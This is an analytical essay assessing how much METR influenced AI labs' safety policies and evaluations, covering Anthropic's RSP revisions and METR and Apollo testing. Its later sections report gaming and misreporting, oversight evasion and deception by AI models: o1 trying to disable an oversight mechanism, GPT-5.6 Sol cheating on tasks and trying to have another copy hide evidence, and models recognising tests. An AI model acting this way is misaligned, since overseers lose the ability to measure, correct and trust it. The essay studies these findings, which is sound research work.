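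Shared wording sometimes reveals unacknowledged borrowing. ARC Evals used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. OpenAI used the same phrase in October 2023 when it listed the risks its new team would track, and the critical level for autonomy in its framework describes a model that can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild". OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, ARC Evals' parent, test GPT-4 for this ability before release, so it could have learned the concept then. The shared wording is some evidence that ARC Evals shaped which risks OpenAI worried about, but weaker evidence that it persuaded OpenAI to have a framework.

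Even this trace is now fainter. In METR's December 2025 list of the dangers each policy covers, autonomous replication appears by name only for Magic's policy.

The wording of Google DeepMind's framework suggests that it drew on Anthropic's policy. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* reports that the first version called for a "safety buffer" of at least sixfold effective compute and for tests after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy had the same two figures. ARC Evals' main page gives neither, but it came with a separate guide to sample wording, which a donor would want to rule out as a common source. If Google DeepMind did work from Anthropic's text, ARC Evals influenced it mostly through Anthropic. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* doesn't settle the matter, because near the start it links to the UK paper, a METR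 page, Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's framework together.

METR makes a stronger claim about its role in some places than in others. On its website, it writes that it "prototyped" the approach, which leaves open whether others contributed. In the December 2025 comparison, it writes that it "initially introduced" the concept in 2023. Anthropic's announcement supports the stronger wording, but ARC Evals claims less on its September 2023 page, where it cites earlier discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator, the British Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan and Anthropic, and warns that people may mean different things by the term.

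### Did METR cause the adoption?

METR may have devised the policies and led the labs to adopt them. But the labs may have developed the idea with METR, or governments may have been about to demand such policies anyway.

In Anthropic's case, joint development fits the evidence best. If METR had devised the idea alone, we would expect a finished proposal that predates Anthropic's policy, but the published record contains none. When Anthropic wrote its own commitments, it described ARC Evals' framework as still in development, and each organisation cited the other within a week. Anthropic also contributed ideas that are missing from ARC Evals' description, such as the safety levels.

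Joint work can still count as influence if Anthropic would not have produced a similar policy by itself, or would have taken much longer. But neither of the reasons Anthropic gave for its policy depends on ARC Evals. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive said that the difficulty of measuring AI risks had led the company to develop its RSP, and stressed how quickly AI was moving. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic adds that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

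The acknowledgements are therefore better evidence that ARC Evals changed the contents of Anthropic's policy than that it brought the policy forward by at least a year. Suppose a donor starts out 30% confident in each claim. Anthropic might print such specific thanks 70% of the time if ARC Evals had changed the contents and 15% of the time if it hadn't, which would raise the donor's confidence in the first claim to 67%. For the second claim, the figures might be 80% and 40%, because Anthropic would probably have thanked its advisers even if it had been going to write a policy anyway. Confidence in that claim would rise only to 46%. These probabilities are invented, but any sensible ones would give a similar gap.

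The British government's request makes it seem even less likely that, without ARC Evals, Anthropic would have adopted its policy a year later. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the government publicly asked seven companies how they would handle responsible capability scaling, and Anthropic would have had to answer. It seems more plausible that Anthropic would have adopted the policy some months later or made a vaguer promise to pause.

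Government pressure explains much of the later timing. OpenAI announced its framework the day before Britain published the companies' answers. Google DeepMind released its own a few days before the Seoul summit, and *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* hopes that the lab was simply rushing to have something out in time. The nine later companies published after the Seoul pledge, although evidently not every signatory produced a policy.

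But government pressure explains the contents of the early policies less well. The UK paper lists six of its nine areas as already covered by the voluntary commitments that leading companies made in July 2023 on matters such as testing, security and research. Responsible capability scaling was not one of the six. The thresholds and the readiness to pause must have come from elsewhere, and ARC Evals and Anthropic were both working on them. The Seoul summit can't have caused OpenAI's framework either, because OpenAI published it five months before the summit. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) cites that earlier framework when reporting on the company's summit promises.

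The larger difficulty is that ARC Evals may have helped shape the governments' demands. The UK paper thanks the Alignment Research Center, along with nine other contributors or groups of contributors, for help such as commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. If the Center supplied the section on capability scaling, a lab that wrote a policy to satisfy the UK government was partly responding to ARC Evals. In that case, a donor who credited the policy entirely to governments would underestimate METR's influence.

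However, the acknowledgement doesn't show who contributed which parts. The list also includes RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the government shared the document with the companies before publication, so Anthropic could have been the source of the same section.

Joint development is the strongest of the three explanations for Anthropic's policy. ARC Evals played a part in what that policy contained and when it appeared, though the size of that part is uncertain. For OpenAI, the evidence supports some influence on the policy's contents, alongside the company's earlier experience and pressure from the summit. Direct influence on Google DeepMind's first framework is hard to see. For the nine later companies, the Seoul pledge is the obvious immediate cause, and METR's contribution depends largely on how much METR had shaped the policies and government papers that those companies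 could copy.

### Once governments require it

ARC Evals described RSPs as a first step that labs could take themselves, and said it had not designed them for policymakers. Governments took up the idea anyway. The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to defining measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier beyond the model's present abilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. METR's December 2025 comparison prints both provisions beneath the companies' own thresholds.

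These rules could make METR's early work more valuable than if it had led only to voluntary policies, because they apply to companies that might never have listened to a nonprofit and make it harder for a lab to drop the idea. But crediting METR for the rules also requires assuming that lawmakers drew on RSPs, rather than devising thresholds themselves or taking them from another industry. The rules' resemblance to RSPs shows that this is possible but doesn't establish it.

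The rules also make later adoption weaker evidence of METR's influence. No law required companies to publish thresholds in 2023, but a company that publishes them under Senate Bill 53 would have sufficient reason to do so even if METR had never existed. METR also now has several routes into the regulatory process, including a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, so its influence on labs is hard to separate from its influence on regulators.

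Matching language also becomes weaker evidence of influence. In August 2025, METR released a template safety framework into the public domain, with sample wording that any company may copy (METR, 2025). An older version of the template followed the third draft of the EU Code. If a new policy resembles the template, its drafters may have used METR's text, or they may have read the Code instead.

In Befani's figures, finding a large amount of identical text raised a donor's confidence in a claim of influence from 30% to 81%, because Befani put the probability of finding it without influence at only 5%. If a shared legal source raises that probability to 40%, the same discovery raises the donor's confidence only to 35%.

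## Checking whether adoption changed what the lab does

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI has no procedure linking breaches of its safety thresholds to decisions about deploying models. A nonprofit whose ideas went into xAI's frontier safety policy could truthfully tell donors that the company had adopted them, even if adopting them didn't change which models xAI released or when.

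A lab has to get through four stages before adoption makes anyone safer. These stages match the end of the causal chain, except that changing a document and changing a practice are separate stages, because a donor needs different evidence for each.

1. The lab adopts a text. The published policy shows this.
2. The lab runs a procedure. Its staff carry out the tests and write the reports that the policy describes, and dated results show that they did.
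3. A decision changes, such as whether to release a model. Someone has to establish what the lab had been planning to do.
4. Harm becomes less likely. The safeguard has to work against real attackers or misbehaving models, and attackers must not have an equally good alternative.

Published ratings of AI companies deal mostly with the first two.

### What compliance studies measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of what AI companies promised with what they did. It turns the eight commitments, which the companies mostly made in 2023, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two authors independently scored all 16 signatories on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and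 Apple lowest, at 13%.

A company got a point only if the authors found adequate proof in documents it had published by the end of 2024. A zero therefore doesn't mean that the company broke its promise. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, for instance, but some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, and some hardly develop models at all. (The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators.)

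A high score can also mislead. Fourteen companies received the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed next, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. In that case, those companies would have scored well without signing anything. The paper's recommendation is that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which is what a donor would need to know.

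SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, has rated the text of the twelve frontier safety policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic's policy scored highest with 34%, Cohere's lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These standards are demanding for a young industry, but a policy that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

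Their most useful finding for a donor is that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. Nobody can show that a lab broke a promise to consider something, so influence on a text like this would be hard to trace into the later stages even with a lot of information about the lab.

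The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes a broader assessment. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Each expert graded only some of the six subject areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The table shows some of the grades for four labs alongside their scores on the White House commitments.

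| Lab | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Grade for frontier safety policy, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the 2024 scores) | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | C- | D+ |

One part of the index grades the risk assessments that companies have carried out, so it gives better evidence about the second stage than SaferAI's scores. But the Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It also took its indicators for safety policies, and some of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI, so if the two ratings agree about a lab's policy, a donor should count them as less than two independent pieces of evidence.

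All four labs in the table have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, according to the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Anthropic's retreat is the most relevant to METR, because Anthropic gave METR the most credit for its original policy.

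### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares it with the earlier versions. The table gives the main differences. ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, with an exception if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections | No promise to pause |
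| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections, whatever competitors do |
| Theft of model weights by states | Strong security at a higher level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that can do a junior researcher's job | A written case that the risks are acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular decisions | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a Roadmap of non-binding safety goals |

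Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Evidence like this was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic thought it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements for later levels alone.

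Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of RSPs in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the old policy was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have been very damaging, so it was under enormous pressure to find that the model hadn't crossed it. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He also thinks some competitors would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity to overtake it.

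Critics judge the same facts more harshly. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing or doing something similar. Anthropic therefore dropped the promise just as it was becoming likely to matter. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the labs' retreat from their pledges a "moving goalpost", and the Institute wants Anthropic to reverse its own retreat.

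The argument was still going on in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a draft bill, listed RSP v3 among the reasons to doubt what the company stood for. Dario Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including strict filtering of biological content and the delay of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions disadvantaged the company but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

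Williams and Freund initially opposed the revision but came to accept it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry other companies will copy the retreat without adopting the new reporting. But they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't honour.

That seems right as a judgement of the 2026 decision, but it reflects badly on the 2023 promise. Competition between labs was already a problem when Anthropic wrote its first RSP, and Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery either. If these are good reasons not to pause alone, the promise was probably never as strong as it sounded.

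Anthropic has kept running the new procedures. It had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. One of its safety goals was to find jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months early. This is good evidence for the second stage, though Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result.

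Evidence for the third stage needs more detail. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a *Financial Times* report, stated that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP. A donor would want to know which part, and what the company then did differently, before counting this as a changed decision.

### What the revision does to METR's credit

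Suppose a donor had good evidence that METR, then called ARC Evals, persuaded Anthropic to promise to pause. The promise lasted 29 months. If the donor valued it because they expected it to stop Anthropic at a dangerous moment, they should now give METR almost no credit for that benefit.

The donor should also conclude that the promise was worth less than it seemed in 2023. Karnofsky does not believe a policy like this will make any frontier AI company unilaterally pause or slow down significantly. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to do so. The same doubt applies to the pause conditions in other labs' policies, so the donor should lower any estimate of METR's effect on the whole industry too.

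METR can still take credit for whatever the policy achieved while it was in force, and for the parts that survive. Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Karnofsky thinks that most of the old policy's force came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. He grants that the threat of having to stop training was a stronger incentive than embarrassment, but he is fairly optimistic that more specific and realistic goals will make up for losing it. If he is right, Anthropic kept most of what was useful about the idea. He is not a neutral judge, since he helped create RSPs and was defending his own revision, but he saw the policy at work from inside the company.

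ARC Evals' proposal already had an exception for dangerous rivals, on condition that the developer admitted its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic has therefore moved further from its own 2023 promise than from ARC Evals' proposal, though it hasn't quite kept to the proposal either. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, version 3.0 requires it to explain how its risks and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it did to warn the public. Karnofsky says he would now tone down ARC Evals' language about unacceptable and immediate danger, the part that would have made the admission embarrassing.

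### When influence does harm

Proof that a nonprofit influenced a lab should encourage a donor only if the influence made things better. In 2023, critics of RSPs argued that these policies could make things worse, because governments might accept the labs' own policies in place of stricter rules, and the public might believe that the labs had the danger under control when they didn't.

The expected value of a nonprofit's influence is

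P(influence) × (value of what happened − value of what would have happened without it).

The term in brackets can be negative. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 70% chance that RSPs did 10 units of good and a 30% chance that they prevented a law that would have done 30 units of good. The term is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. If the donor is 60% confident that METR was responsible, the expected value is 0.6 × −2 = −1.2, and proof that METR was responsible would lower it to −2. These numbers are invented, but they show why a donor can't wait until the question of influence is settled before asking whether RSPs did harm.

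Defenders answer the first worry by saying that stricter rules weren't available. Karnofsky writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs. He hoped that if politicians cared about AI risk, regulation would build on the labs' policies as a minimum, and that if they didn't, the policies might be the best anyone could get. He has also found that policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice can be followed without slowing the industry down, so a practice that labs already follow is much easier to require by law.

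California, New York and the EU now require large AI developers to have something like an RSP, so the voluntary policies didn't prevent all regulation. But Karnofsky concedes that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. This record fits both the critics' view that RSPs led lawmakers to settle for requiring a document and the defenders' view that lawmakers would have passed nothing stronger anyway. To show that RSPs displaced a stricter law, a critic would have to identify a proposal that had a real chance of passing and show that lawmakers dropped it because the labs already had policies.

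There is better evidence of false assurance. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it changes nothing. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but Williams and Freund agree that it failed to correct the impression. Some employees, donors and lawmakers may have pushed less hard for other protections as a result. Nobody has measured how many did, so the size of this harm is unknown.

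New laws should reduce this problem by penalising labs that ignore their own policies. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. However, Anthropic addresses the new laws partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin describes this as weaker than the RSP and says it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. A donor who hears that a nonprofit shaped a lab's policy should therefore check whether the state can enforce that particular policy.

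### The safeguards Anthropic added in 2025

The best evidence that an RSP can change a lab's decisions is that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people with modest resources and expertise to make chemical or biological weapons.

The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous material. Besides doing the research, Anthropic's staff had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get the partners that sell access to its models to apply the same rules. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder for a thief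 to copy a model's weights.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to these jailbreaks without "something very much like the RSP". Its researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a citation or an acknowledgement, because someone who advised on the work says what the company would have done otherwise. He was also arguing for replacing the old policy at the time, so he had some reason to play down its successes.

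He also describes the costs. He is unsure whether resistance to these particular jailbreaks was worth the effort, and he says the security rules may have led Anthropic to neglect many small, ordinary improvements in favor of protecting model weights. Staff disagreed about whether the security standard was meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

There are further reasons for caution about the third stage. Anthropic says it introduced the safeguards "at reasonable costs", so this was a smaller sacrifice than delaying or cancelling a model would have been. Some other companies have also introduced classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic counts this as a success for its RSP, but it could also mean that a lab in Anthropic's position would have built them anyway. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also lists a revision dated 14 May 2025, the same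 month as the activation. A donor should compare the policy before and after that revision, because a lab can meet a standard by relaxing it as well as by improving its safeguards.

It is harder to say whether the safeguards made harm less likely. More than nine months after the activation, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from its models had been high. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Gray Swan also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Anthropic's classifiers would prevent little harm if a would-be attacker could get the same help from an open-weight model.

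Even if the RSP did produce these safeguards, METR's share of the credit is uncertain. ARC Evals may have led Anthropic to adopt its policy sooner, but the safeguards may not have depended on that timing. If Anthropic had adopted the same policy a year later, in September 2024, the policy would still have been in place eight months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, though with less time to prepare. The safeguards probably depended on ARC Evals only if Anthropic would have written a vaguer policy without its help, with no firm link between a dangerous ability and a required protection.

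That is possible, because the link was central to ARC Evals' proposal. But Anthropic added the safety levels itself, and it specifically thanked ARC Evals for advice on testing for autonomous abilities rather than biological weapons. Suppose a donor is 80% confident that the policy produced the safeguards and, as in the earlier example, 67% confident that ARC Evals changed the policy's contents. If the donor then gives a 50% chance that those changes included this link, the probability that the safeguards depended on ARC Evals is 0.8 × 0.67 × 0.5, or about 27%. The 50% is little more than a guess, and seeing early drafts of Anthropic's policy could raise or lower it substantially.

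### What to ask for at each stage

- Text: every dated version of the policy, the clauses that the nonprofit contributed, and whether those clauses are still in force and legally enforceable.
- Procedure: dated test results and reports, with the name of anyone outside the lab who checked them.
- Decision: one specific decision, what the lab had planned before it, what the change cost, and someone at the lab who can say whether the policy made the difference.
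- Harm: independent tests of the safeguard under sustained attack, and an estimate of how much help an attacker could get from other models.

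## Reading model access before release

In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists fifteen reports on AI models that it published between March 2023 and September 2026. It wrote three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement, and it labels the other twelve "Partnership". A donor who simply counts partnerships would give the same weight to very different levels of access. METR never saw the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, but it had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw reasoning.

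### What to ask about an evaluation

- Who asked for it? A lab that goes looking for help with a problem probably means to use the answer. A lab that accepts an evaluator's offer, or follows a rule, may not.
- Which version did the evaluator test? An early version may lack abilities that the released model has, or have faults that the lab has since fixed.
- How long did the evaluator have? Tests often need repairing and repeating, and a result that arrives just before a launch leaves the lab little time to act.
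- What could the evaluator see? It may have had only the model's answers, or also its reasoning, its internal workings and the lab's account of how it trained the model.
- What decision depended on the result? The best answer names a release or safeguard that the lab had agreed in advance to reconsider.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale that helps establish what an evaluator could see.

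| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes including the reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
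| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can inspect all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues treat time separately. Outsiders' access before release ranges from none or less than a week to more than 20 business days. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues think their three levels match the Code's three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes.

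Deeper access mainly helps evaluators avoid false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability the model has. It also requires more from the lab, so it is a stronger sign that the lab takes the work seriously. Most evaluations still involve shallow access. Charnock and colleagues find that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

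### METR, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5

The table follows six of METR's twelve partnership reports.

| Model and date of report | What METR had | What limited the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Several early versions | No final version, no fine-tuning, no expected effect on release |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | An earlier version, with some technical background | Access came a week before release |
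| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks, reasoning in some tests, answers about training | The best time to add safeguards had passed |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Reasoning, and OpenAI's statements about training and expected abilities | The conclusions rested partly on those statements |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final version, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, information about incidents | The model cheated too often for METR to measure it well |
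| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Ten business days of access, for five tasks | No verdict on Anthropic's thresholds or the model's alignment |

METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks). In a passage of the GPT-4 system card that METR quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that the released model could handle longer texts and solve problems better, both of which it thought were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI added that nobody could reliably judge the released model until METR had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning.

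METR later gave this lack of access as one reason for not calling the work an audit. Its priority was to develop methods that a government, a lab's own team or another outside group could use. A donor who funds METR for its methods can reasonably count the GPT-4 pilot as useful practice. But the pilot is almost no evidence that METR influenced the release, since there was no formal expectation that it would.

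METR was still getting late access to unfinished models in early 2025. The one-week figure in the table comes from Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of METR's report on GPT-4.5.

The GPT-5 evaluation went much further. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR thought the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to sabotage AI development, or to copy itself and survive without human help.

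These conclusions would be wrong if GPT-5 had deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. METR used another model to check the reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of this. But when METR's staff read some of the reasoning themselves, they saw that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test and changed its approach. In one run, it correctly identified the METR task it was working on.

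METR therefore needed to know how OpenAI had trained the model. It gave the company a new "assurance checklist" and reported that the answers made it more confident in its results. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR was relying on OpenAI's word, but without these answers it would have had less reason to trust its own measurements.

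The checklist may be METR's clearest effect on OpenAI in these evaluations. METR notes that OpenAI supplied similar statements for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI updated its answers to a METR questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling an outside evaluator about training had become something like a regular practice. OpenAI is unlikely to have answered these particular questions if METR hadn't asked them, although another evaluator might have asked something similar.

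It is harder to find an effect on GPT-5 itself. METR's findings were reassuring, so they gave OpenAI nothing to fix. When an evaluation goes well, a donor cannot tell what the lab would have done with a bad result. By contrast, the same system card reports that FAR.AI, another safety organisation, spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse and found several partial weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that it was acting on some of them and would strengthen the system after release. Labs do sometimes admit that an outsider's finding led to a change, at least when the finding is a specific fault that engineers can repair.

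METR had the most access for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its main measurement failed. In its summary, METR (2026) reports that the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated such attempts:

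- about 11 hours if it counted them as failures
- about 71 hours if it discarded them, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes

METR considered none of these figures robust, but still concluded that the model didn't meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, mostly because of the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The lab's own information supported the conclusion better than the outside test did.

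OpenAI had also told METR about incidents of the model misbehaving inside the company, including times it tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR called OpenAI's detection and reporting of such behaviour "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment". But METR doesn't identify in its summary any change to the model or its release that resulted from its work. METR also warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

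METR (2026) asked whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not set out to check whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion without METR, because it had its own measurements. METR's visible effect is a supporting sentence in the system card.

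METR's access to OpenAI's models deepened between 2023 and 2026, as METR gained the final version, the model's reasoning and much more background information. The information improved most. On the scale above, access to the models themselves seems to have stayed black-box, because an evaluator can read a model's reasoning, or test a version with fewer safeguards, without seeing its internals. Access also may not have improved steadily across the industry, since METR had less time with Opus 5.5 in 2026 than with GPT-5 a year earlier.

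METR has also reviewed labs' reports on their own models, and an effect may be easier to find there. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received unredacted drafts in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report of 11 February and then a second version received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. A donor could compare the two versions with METR's first review to find out whether its comments prompted the revision.

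OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss would be an even easier example to check. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for this model together with OpenAI's follow-up. Few evaluators publish both, and a donor needs both to see which advice the lab took.

### Apollo Research and the problem of models that recognise tests

Apollo's tests of o1 in 2024 were among the first to look for scheming in a frontier model before release. Apollo gave the model a goal and an opportunity to pursue it by deception. In one scenario, o1 learned that an oversight mechanism stood in its way and tried to switch it off in about 5% of runs. OpenAI published Apollo's findings in o1's system card and released the model, so the visible effect of the tests was again on the system card.

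Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo tested an early snapshot of the model and advised against deploying it, even inside the company, because of how much scheming and deception it found. Anthropic said it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions, which it said it had largely fixed in the final model.

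Apollo's advice applied to a snapshot that Anthropic never released to the public, so releasing a later version didn't contradict it. It's unclear whether the advice made the model safer, because Anthropic already knew about the problem and might have fixed it on the same schedule without Apollo. The system card gives Apollo's results only for the snapshot, so readers can't see how the final model would have done on the same tests.

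Anthropic published advice from Apollo that reflected badly on its own model, risking more damage to its reputation than most citations would. This is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to let Apollo's findings be known. To decide whether Apollo also changed the model, a donor would need to know when Apollo reported its results, when Anthropic began the fix, and whether Anthropic's engineers used any of Apollo's examples.

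Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5 was larger, covering 26 tests and more than 4,600 samples, and OpenAI let Apollo read a limited amount of the model's internal reasoning. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for the earlier model o3. The rate depended strongly on the instructions. In one test, GPT-5 was under pressure to report false results, for example to keep an aircraft in service. It did so 3.4% of the time when it had a weak goal and 20.7% when Apollo told it that the goal was its only measure of success.

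OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when it couldn't complete a task, and that could explain some of the improvement over o3. Apollo measured the improvement, but the system card doesn't credit Apollo with causing it.

A month later, OpenAI published *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), joint research with Apollo that comes closer to changing how a lab trains its models. The two organisations tested a way to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. Apollo led the evaluations and built some of the training environments.

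| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling ordinary use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but deception in the more ordinary conversations fell by only about half. The two measures use different methods, which could explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that the models had become better at recognising Apollo's tests.

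When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning, the models schemed more, and when they added such thoughts, the models schemed less. The training had also made the models more aware of being tested. OpenAI accepted that this could account for some of the reduction in scheming, in which case the training would help less in real use.

The same problem affected the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo also had early access to that model and found that it mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The model may have noticed the tests less often, or noticed them without saying so. Transformer thinks the finding might complicate METR's reassurance about OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour. METR had itself raised the related worry that if future models misbehave less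 in tests, they may simply have learned to avoid detection.

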